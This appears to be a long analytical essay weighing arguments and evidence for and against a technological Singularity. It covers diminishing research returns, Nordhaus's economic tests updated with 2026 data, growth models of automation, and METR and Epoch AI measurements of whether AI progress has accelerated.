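Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, have a different objection. They think much writing about the Singularity treats its outcome as inevitable and then looks for a route to it. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that the Singularity would come than he was about the technical process, which he considered unimportant. Kurzweil traces his law of accelerating returns to the Big Bang and calls the Singularity our "destiny". Someone who assumes the outcome is inevitable must treat any setback as a delay rather than as evidence against the forecast.

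More cautious writers treat a transformation by AI as likely but not certain. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that it would happen only if current trends continued and superintelligence was feasible, and he guaranteed neither. Fisher and Severini suspect that such writers still end up assuming it is certain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments. But Singularity thinking was common among AI researchers at the time, and those who expected human-level AI may have been more willing to answer. The surveys could therefore have reflected the assumption he was trying to avoid.

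Fisher and Severini hold the sceptics to the same standard. Modis treats the S-curve as a law of nature, which they say assumes what it is meant to explain. They think the whole debate depends on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it; how far ahead it is reasonable to predict technology; and whether progress will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate.

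This objection seems too pessimistic. The elasticity test only requires deciding whether a machine makes research go faster, not whether it is truly intelligent. People can learn how far ahead they can predict by scoring old forecasts. Nobody can prove what technology will do over centuries, but whether a particular measure sped up over five years is an ordinary empirical question. The charge of treating the Singularity as inevitable is fair against Vinge's early writing and against Kurzweil, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who gives the Singularity a probability of 10% and says what would lower it.

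Their most useful point for forecasters is that belief in the Singularity can help to bring it about. If governments and companies think that human-level AI is coming whatever they do, each has a reason to build it first, and their spending makes it more likely. Rising investment in chips would then match Kurzweil's curves, but it would be as much evidence of investors' beliefs as of any law of technology. People could also change the outcome by changing their minds. A forecast of AI progress should therefore state how much spending and what regulation it assumes, so that readers don't mistake a change in either for a success or failure of the theory.

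## The case that diminishing returns will prevent it

Some sceptics think the singularity hypothesis is clear enough to judge and probably false. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines could have general intelligence and might approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that believers expect next. He defines the singularity as a process in which AI systems improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until humanity's future depends on them. Most advocates imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold and then becomes infinite, all within 18 months.

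Thorstad argues that a claim as unusual as the Singularity needs unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off. In an earlier draft, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind the Singularity "implausible", but in the published paper he calls them "undersupported". The milder word suits his argument better, since he spends much of the paper identifying gaps in other people's reasoning.

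The philosopher David Chalmers claims that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than the average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

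### The eighteen-fold fall

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish that are near the surface and easy to fool get caught first, which leaves the deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.

His main example, computer chips, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth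 as much to the growth rate. Other ways of counting the industry's research give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, or 21 to 22 doublings. An 18-fold increase in effort over that many doublings means each one took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, finds it odd that anyone expected the later doublings to be as easy as the first.

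Bloom and colleagues found milder diminishing returns in chips than in any other case where they calculated a positive figure. They measured them with β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find in Jones's growth model. β is 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and as high as 7.2 for corn yields. Productivity per researcher still fell quickly in chips because companies expanded their research so fast.

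Progress can accelerate while productivity falls if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that AI systems did all the chip research, and that each doubling of transistors doubled the number of AI researchers. Each doubling would be 14% harder than the last, but with twice the workforce it would take only 57% as long. If the first took 24 months, the next two would take about 14 and 8 months, and an infinite number of doublings would take about four years and eight months in total. Without diminishing returns they would take four years, so the 18-fold fall in productivity would delay the asymptote by only eight months.

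If the figure for the whole economy applied instead, each doubling would take more than ten times as much research as the last, so even with twice the workforce it would take about five times as long. The result depends on whether AI research is more like chips or more like the rest of the economy, which the returns ratio is meant to measure.

In reply to a related objection, Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problems, not the researchers, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty. That seems right, but he also notes that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces, and it doesn't limit how much research AI systems could supply. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of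 thousands, possibly within a few years. If those AI workers were as useful as people, this growth would exceed the increase that took the chip industry 43 years.

The chip data are stronger evidence against Bostrom's model. In that model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. He bases this assumption on the claim that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was far from constant.

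But he goes too far when he says the corrected model would not produce even exponential growth. Adjusting for the 18-fold rise in effort lowers the exponent in the growth equation from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1. To rule out an explosion, he also needs his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

Diminishing returns could also get worse as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues found that cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then much less productive. In 1985 each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 1985 would have wrongly expected productivity to keep rising, and the same could happen with AI software.

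But diminishing returns are mainly a problem for long-range forecasts. Thorstad concedes that they may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A few years of rapid acceleration would matter a great deal to a forecaster, even if AI never became a thousand times more intelligent than people.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar argument about brain science in 2011. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (alfin2200, 2011) quotes their objection that Kurzweil's laws of progress "will work until they don't". They thought human-level AI would need much better software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. Allen expected a "complexity brake" to slow brain research, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated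 the next level turns out to be.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to the software in this argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none would succeed by 2045.

Kurzweil replied that a trend can be reliable even when its parts are unpredictable. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very accurately. He also repeated his argument from the small size of the genome, and added that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore contain a lot of repetition.

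The comparison with a gas is weak, because physicists can explain why molecules average out as they do, and nobody has an equally good explanation for why inventions should. His point about the genome is better because it gives a reason to think the complexity is limited, although even a short set of rules can take a long time to discover.

AI Impacts notes that Allen gives no measurements of progress in brain science or AI, so he cannot show that progress will be too slow to meet a particular date. The brake may well apply to neuroscience, but training neural networks has not required the detailed understanding of the brain that Allen thought AI developers would probably need. That leaves his general claim that each advance makes the next one harder.

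### Steps that cannot be hurried

Thorstad next argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 10 days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI systems made everything else instantaneous, the project would still take 10 days.

He expects many such steps in hardware, where companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. AI might speed these up, but probably not by a factor of thousands overnight. Software could have bottlenecks too, if today's best algorithms are already close to the best possible. The evidence for that is weak, since Epoch AI found that algorithms were improving quickly up to 2023.

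Thorstad writes both that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and that it could halt an intelligence explosion, but his argument supports only the first claim. In the example, research still becomes ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of projects into a year. AI researchers might also avoid the slow step by running smaller experiments, as Eth and Davidson suggest. A step that nobody could shorten would rule out an asymptote, for the reason Ord gives, but it would still allow very rapid progress.

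Judgement could be another bottleneck. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did not have access to the papers, and the human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents were good at the engineering but bad at choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had failed.

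Salvaggio doubts that gains from training on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to open-ended research. The study is good evidence about the models it tested, but the result may not hold for later ones, because a new training method could improve an AI system's judgement quite suddenly. Physical limits are likely to change more slowly, since a chip factory takes years to build whoever designs it.

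His other objection, which may be harder to overcome, is that copies of one AI system tend to converge on the same ideas because they have the same training. A hundred thousand copies might therefore do much less than a hundred thousand different people, which weakens the argument that numbers can compensate for diminishing returns.

Physical limits are the most certain obstacle but the least useful for forecasting. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits can overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes, correctly, that any route to better AI will eventually meet such limits, but as with Modis's S-curves, this doesn't tell a forecaster when. An explosion in software alone also wouldn't need smaller transistors.

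### What more computation buys

Finally, Thorstad argues that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

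If he is right, exponential growth in intelligence would take an extraordinary amount of computation. If every tenfold increase in computation added one point to some scale of ability, doubling a score from 10 to 20 would take ten billion times as much computation, and doubling it again to 40 would take 10^20 times as much as that. Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, similarly suspects that a mind twice as intelligent is more than twice as hard to create.

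Scaling laws show diminishing returns in language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text. A model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model gives the correct word a higher probability. A scaling law relates this error to model size, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. It is usually a power law, which means that cutting the error by a given percentage always requires multiplying the computation by the same factor.

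For example, suppose that each tenfold increase in computation lowers the error by 10%. If the error starts at 2, it falls to 1.8 with ten times the computation, 1.62 with 100 times and about 1.46 with 1,000 times. Halving it to 1 would take almost four million times the original computation.

These returns look terrible partly because of the units. The error is a logarithm, like a chess rating. When it falls from 2 to 1.8, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct word rises from about 14% to 17%. Over a 100-word passage, that makes the correct text about 485 million times as probable. Neither the error nor the probability measures intelligence, so neither can show whether the gain in ability was small or enormous.

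Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest another that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which came out after his paper, is a reasonable candidate, though an imperfect guide to research ability. Scaling laws leave out improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

The more serious problem for Thorstad is that a feedback loop may not need researchers to become more intelligent. In what Ord calls a labour explosion, a growing number of copies of the same AI system drives the loop, whatever the scaling laws imply about training a better one. Thorstad's argument is much stronger if extra copies mostly repeat one another's work, because progress would then depend on better systems, which are expensive to train.

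### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) ask how quickly AI will change the world outside the laboratory. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI will have little effect. They contrast their view with the view of AI as a potential superintelligence.

In slides about the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing products, and diffusion, in which people take up those products and adapt to them. A large language model is a new method, and a code editor built around it is a product. Early adoption might mean individuals using the editor to make simple apps. Progress in methods doesn't guarantee progress in products or diffusion, and Narayanan warns that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful.

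One new model is therefore poor evidence for or against their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, calls it "strange" that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release, apparently because the model had disappointed people. Data on how people use AI would test their view better.

But slow adoption elsewhere does not slow a company that uses AI in its own research. It can give a new system to its staff without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that the company's staff wrote code much as other technology companies did in 2021–2023, then began using chatbots to write short pieces, and later had agents that could write entire files. By May 2026, according to Salvaggio, Anthropic was reporting that its AI, Claude, had written 80% of the code the company added to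 its software. That is very quick adoption, though writing code is only part of research.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan defended the normal technology framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said recursive self-improvement could cause. He added that he was not losing sleep over it. The framework cannot by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, since it applies only if one does not happen.

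Slow adoption is a better argument against Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, which requires AI to transform human life and not only AI research. A hospital or a school may take years to reorganise around a new technology, even if the technology is improving every month. Slow adoption could also affect AI research indirectly, because AI companies need money for chips and electricity and may not be able to afford enough of either if customers are slow to find uses for their products.

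## What economic data show

If AI were about to transform the whole economy, as Kurzweil's version of the Singularity requires, the change should appear in government statistics at some point. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, proposed signs to look for in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015, revised in 2017 and published as a journal article in 2021. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but growth in the economy as a whole did not speed up (Nordhaus, 2017). He asked what would have to be true for cheaper computing to make the rest of the economy grow faster.

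### Whether information can replace other things

Nordhaus's answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever is getting cheaper. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1% relative to other inputs. If the elasticity is 1.25, businesses use 1.25% more computing relative to those inputs, so computing takes a growing share of their spending. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 0.8% more and the share shrinks. Computing could then become almost free and still hardly matter, because the economy would be held back by things computers can't supply, such as food.

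Substitution could happen in what people consume or in how businesses produce. Nordhaus thinks substitution in consumption cannot bring about a Singularity, because at most it would raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving sector. He found that, across 89 categories of American spending going back to 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1% a year.

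Production is different because computers are themselves products. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital, and the growth of output is

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

Here Y is output, K is the quantity of capital, A is its quality, L is labour, and g is the percentage growth rate of each. The weight α is capital's share of national income. When the elasticity is above 1 and capital improves quickly, α rises towards 1, so output growth depends increasingly on the fast-growing input. Better capital also produces more output, part of which people save and invest in more capital.

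In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and the quality of capital improves by 10% a year. Nothing dramatic happens for decades because, with that elasticity, doubling the effective capital per worker (quality times quantity) raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only 15%. For capital's share to go from a third to 80%, effective capital per worker has to increase about 33,000-fold. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a Singularity, at around that point, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers end up with a tiny share of income, but their wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80.

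The growth rate in this model eventually rises exponentially but stays finite at every date. Nordhaus's Singularity is therefore super-exponential growth without a mathematical singularity, roughly the shape Kurzweil preferred.

### The six tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What to measure | What the model predicts | What the data showed | Result |
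|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1; estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
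| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90 and 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | About 5% in 1960, 9% in 1990 and 10% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity growth outside the computer industry | Speeds up, if official figures understate how fast computers improve | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

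Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

Nordhaus estimated dates for the two positive results by assuming that the recent pace would continue. Capital's share, growing by 0.47 percentage points a year, would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but called this kind of projection "primitive".

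The first test is the most important for the model but was the least conclusive. In the model, growth eventually explodes if the elasticity is above 1 and stagnates if it is below 1. When Nordhaus assumed no long-term trend in technology, his estimates were slightly above 1. When he allowed for technology that steadily favoured one input over the other, they fell below 1. Other economists' estimates ranged from about 0.7 to 1.25.

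In the sixth test, Nordhaus responded to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who thought productivity was rising quickly but statisticians were failing to measure it. If they underestimated how much an airline's computers had improved, the airline would appear to get more output from the same inputs, and its measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries. Measured productivity in computers and electronics rose by 7.6% a year, far faster than in any other industry, but growth slowed even there after 2000.

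That leaves the devices and services consumers buy for themselves, which made up about 2.5% of the economy. Nordhaus calculated that understating their productivity growth by 10% a year would hide only 0.025 percentage points of overall growth. This appears to be an arithmetic error, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. Missing 0.25 points is serious when measured growth is 1%, but it is too small to hide anything like a Singularity.

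### What the tests leave out

Robin Hanson welcomed the paper as a good standard for future work, but pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in the simulation accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes". Neither people nor machines in the model get better at research. Capital improves by 10% every year, and growth rises only because the economy comes to depend on capital.

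The failed tests are decent evidence against a gradual takeover of the economy by information capital, at least as of the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up innovation itself. Nordhaus discusses growth models in which knowledge produces more knowledge, but sets them aside, partly because productivity had not accelerated and partly because they assume that research has no diminishing returns.

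One Effective Altruism Forum commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. Others compared his approach with David Roodman's projection, which fits a curve to the long history of a single quantity, allows for chance, and models little of the mechanism. The first commenter still thought the economic evidence alone would put the probability of a Singularity by 2100 below 50%. Growth had been sluggish for about 40 years, and slow periods tend to last, which might delay Roodman's date by 20 to 40 years or more.

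That seems a sensible way to use the tests. They can justify a lower probability of an early transformation, but a projection that assumes steady change cannot rule out sudden change. They are also easy to repeat.

### The figures in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in 2007–2019. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

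These figures are mildly encouraging for anyone who expects acceleration. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so productivity growth has returned to normal after a poor decade. Data for a single quarter are also noisy, and the bureau first estimated this quarter's growth at 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%. It rose by 5.0% at corporations outside finance, which would be remarkable if it lasted, and fell slightly in manufacturing. Nordhaus's test used total factor productivity, which grows more slowly than output per hour because it excludes the effect of giving workers more equipment.

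Capital's share has moved further. Labour received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that labour's share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By a wider measure, workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

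This record is roughly in line with Nordhaus's projection. If all income that doesn't go to labour goes to capital, as he assumes, capital's share is now 47.3%. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, four years earlier than he projected. Barr's figures imply a rise of between 7 and 12 points in 25 years, which would put the date anywhere from the early 2090s to the late 2130s.

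The fall in labour's share also began long before companies could use AI to replace much office work. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the drop came earlier. Nordhaus admitted that economists didn't understand the cause, and suspected that part of the fall came from housing or measurement problems.

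In Nordhaus's simulation, labour's share of income shrinks while pay rises quickly, so wages can help test whether the observed fall in labour's share fits his model. With an elasticity of 1.25, hourly wages should grow four-fifths as fast as output per hour, which would have meant a rise of about 1.9% over the past year. Hourly compensation rose by 0.7% after inflation. One year of data is weak evidence, and consumer prices are not the ideal measure of inflation here, but the data look more like a shift in bargaining power or profits than the beginning of his Singularity.

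Investment in computing has changed the most. Between 2000 and 2012, the quantity of computers in American business grew only about 6% a year faster than output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite Epoch AI's finding that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has more than tripled each year. This figure measures computing power rather than money and covers only AI chips, so it cannot simply replace Nordhaus's figure for information capital.

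His projection is fragile because the same method can give a date more than a century away or less than a decade away, depending on which kind of computing the forecaster extends. Suppose AI chips made up a thousandth of all private capital and continued to get cheaper at the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2022. The value of the stock would grow about 2.5-fold a year and reach 80% of all capital in a little over seven years. That forecast is not credible, because companies would run out of money long before then.

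### Why a fast loop might not show

An early reader of Nordhaus's paper raised the problem of slow adoption. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a Singularity would replace human intelligence. Going from two pilots to one doubles an airline's output per pilot, and going from one to none makes it infinite. His reply explains why the eventual effect could be larger, but it doesn't show that the effect would come sooner, because a pilotless aircraft would still have to be certified.

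An acceleration confined to AI research could be almost invisible in national productivity data. If an industry that accounts for 0.3% of the economy doubled its productivity in a year, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth. A routine revision can be just as large. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, then raised the estimate to 2.4% a month later.

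In the national accounts, statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself by what it costs. If AI doubled the number of discoveries from the same budget, the recorded output of that research would barely change until the discoveries led to products that people bought. Forecasters of machine learning therefore need to measure AI capability directly. The accounts are better suited to showing whether gains in AI have spread and whether they are generating the money to pay for further gains.

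### When the economy pays for the next round

Innovation speeds up in the model of linked research sectors by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. Part of the feedback runs through the economy. AI workers produce more goods, companies invest some of the proceeds in chips, and the chips run more AI workers, some of whom do research. In an earlier literature review, Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share of income, while automating research might not be enough by itself. The linked-sector model shows how automating production and automating research could reinforce each other.

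Whether growth becomes explosive depends on three quantities: labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each area of technology, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Using past data for the first two, Davidson and colleagues find that growth would become explosive once AI could do 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research.

A calculation simpler than their model shows why this number is so low. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks everywhere and the amount of AI labour rises by 1%.

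- Chip research gets 0.13% more effort. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips implies that 1% more effort eventually makes chips 5% better, so they improve by 0.65%.
- Software research also gets 0.13% more effort. With a returns ratio of 1, software improves by 0.13%.
- Production and other research increase total output by about 0.2% once companies have reinvested, if labour's share is 60% and β for the economy as a whole is 3.4. That pays for 0.2% more chips.

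Together these add 0.98% to AI labour, nearly as much as the original 1%. With slightly more automation, each round would be bigger than the one before.

Two-thirds of the total comes from chips. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Their threshold therefore depends on chip research continuing to yield unusually high returns. If those returns were half as large, the simplified calculation would put the threshold at 20% of tasks.

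Davidson and colleagues' result also relies on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, a question Nordhaus could not settle. In Nordhaus's model that value would give steady growth, but in theirs it is enough for an explosion because research also speeds up. If the elasticity were lower, tasks that only people could do would become bottlenecks, so adding more AI workers would achieve less and less, and growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI could still overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

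History gives some reason to think that bottlenecks would limit the growth from automation. Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the tasks that Americans did in 1900, and software has long done much of the detailed work of laying out chips, yet growth has not exploded. The comparison is not decisive, because those technologies were much less versatile than an AI worker that can move from one task to another. But it suggests that 13% is better treated as the lowest plausible threshold for explosive growth than as a best guess.

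The share of automated tasks is also harder to observe than the paper implies. Official statistics report labour's share of income every quarter, but nobody publishes an agreed count of the economy's tasks. If an AI system does most of a task and a person checks the result, a forecaster who counts the task as automated will get a much higher percentage than one who doesn't.

Faster growth could give some warning of an explosion. In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, because each round of extra AI labour leads to another. If each increase produces a further increase half as large, the total effect is doubled, and if the further increase is nine-tenths as large, the total is multiplied by ten. Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to run away. A forecaster who accepts this model should therefore expect a sustained doubling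 of growth before an explosion, unless automation goes from almost nothing to well past 13% within a few years. Official productivity figures do not yet show such a doubling.

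## Whether AI progress has sped up

Measures of AI capability should respond to faster research long before productivity statistics do. Most of the main capability measures have risen faster since 2024, and at one leading company the pace seems to have roughly doubled again since late 2025. It is harder to tell whether progress is still speeding up.

If capability has followed one exponential, a forecaster can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart and ignore the Singularity. If capability switched once to a faster exponential, the forecaster needs a steeper line, but an ordinary improvement in training methods could explain the change. Kurzweil's and Good's versions of the Singularity both imply a curve that keeps getting steeper on that chart, although it need not reach infinity.

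### The time-horizon series

METR's time horizons cover tasks in software engineering and AI research. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of skilled human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each AI model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter horizon, for 80% success.

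Kwa and colleagues reported the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best models then had horizons of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but had few models to judge from.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the series with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends on which models the trend line covers.

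| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The middle row gives a doubling time of about four months. But part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. Measuring the same models on the new set of tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

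The longest tasks are the weakest part of the series. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That 12-fold range equals more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months. Of the 19 tasks in that analysis estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model could already solve 14 at least some of the time.

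Later in 2026, METR estimated a leading model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. This confirms that progress continued, but a lower bound can't show whether it was still accelerating.

### One bend or a continuing curve

The doubling times in the table shrink as the starting date moves later. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in the growth rate. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every three months afterward, a line fitted from 2023 onward would give a doubling time between three and seven months.

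Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the alternatives directly. Its researchers took four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index they built from mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

They fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, a line with one break, several curves that steepen continuously, and a hyperbola with an asymptote. They fitted each curve to the early results only and scored its predictions for the next six months, so that no curve was rewarded for matching the data used to fit it. They then added one more result and repeated the test.

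Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Across these, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but the researchers had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change.

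This result slightly favours one change of slope. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The evidence does not rule out the hyperbola, but a forecaster did not need it to predict the next six months.

A single speedup also has a plausible cause. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Progress sped up mainly on measures of mathematics and programming, which supply many such tasks.

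*METR Time Horizons*, an essay published after the January update, argues that the boost is probably temporary. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget gets a 50-fold increase on top of any growth in the budget itself, but it cannot repeat that increase. The essay predicted that doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027, although it allowed that useful AI assistants might speed up progress instead.

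A temporary boost can still have a lasting effect. The essay puts the doubling time in 2024 and 2025 at 3.5 months. At that rate, the horizon doubles almost seven times in two years, compared with three and a half times at the old rate, so it ends up about ten times as long as it would have been. Even if growth then returned to the old rate, a forecast based on the old trend line would be too low by that factor for years.

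### The signs in spring 2026

The next large jump came from Anthropic, which released Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor and announced the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at four kinds of evidence that a feedback loop has started.

Benchmarks gave mixed evidence of a speed-up. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it roughly on the existing trend. Those estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, so the results differed because of the comparison with other companies' models, and Anthropic may simply have been catching up with them. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little above trend at a 50% success rate, but on trend or slightly below at 80%.

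The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and when two companies grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their total rises. For example, if one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The total can never grow faster than tenfold a year, so this kind of acceleration fades out. Combining capability figures from several AI companies can mislead in the same way.

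Todd also looked at whether AI was making researchers more productive. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought 1.6-fold was more realistic. Research also needs computing power, so Todd calculated that a gain of that size would speed up overall AI progress by only about 20%, too little to explain the jump.

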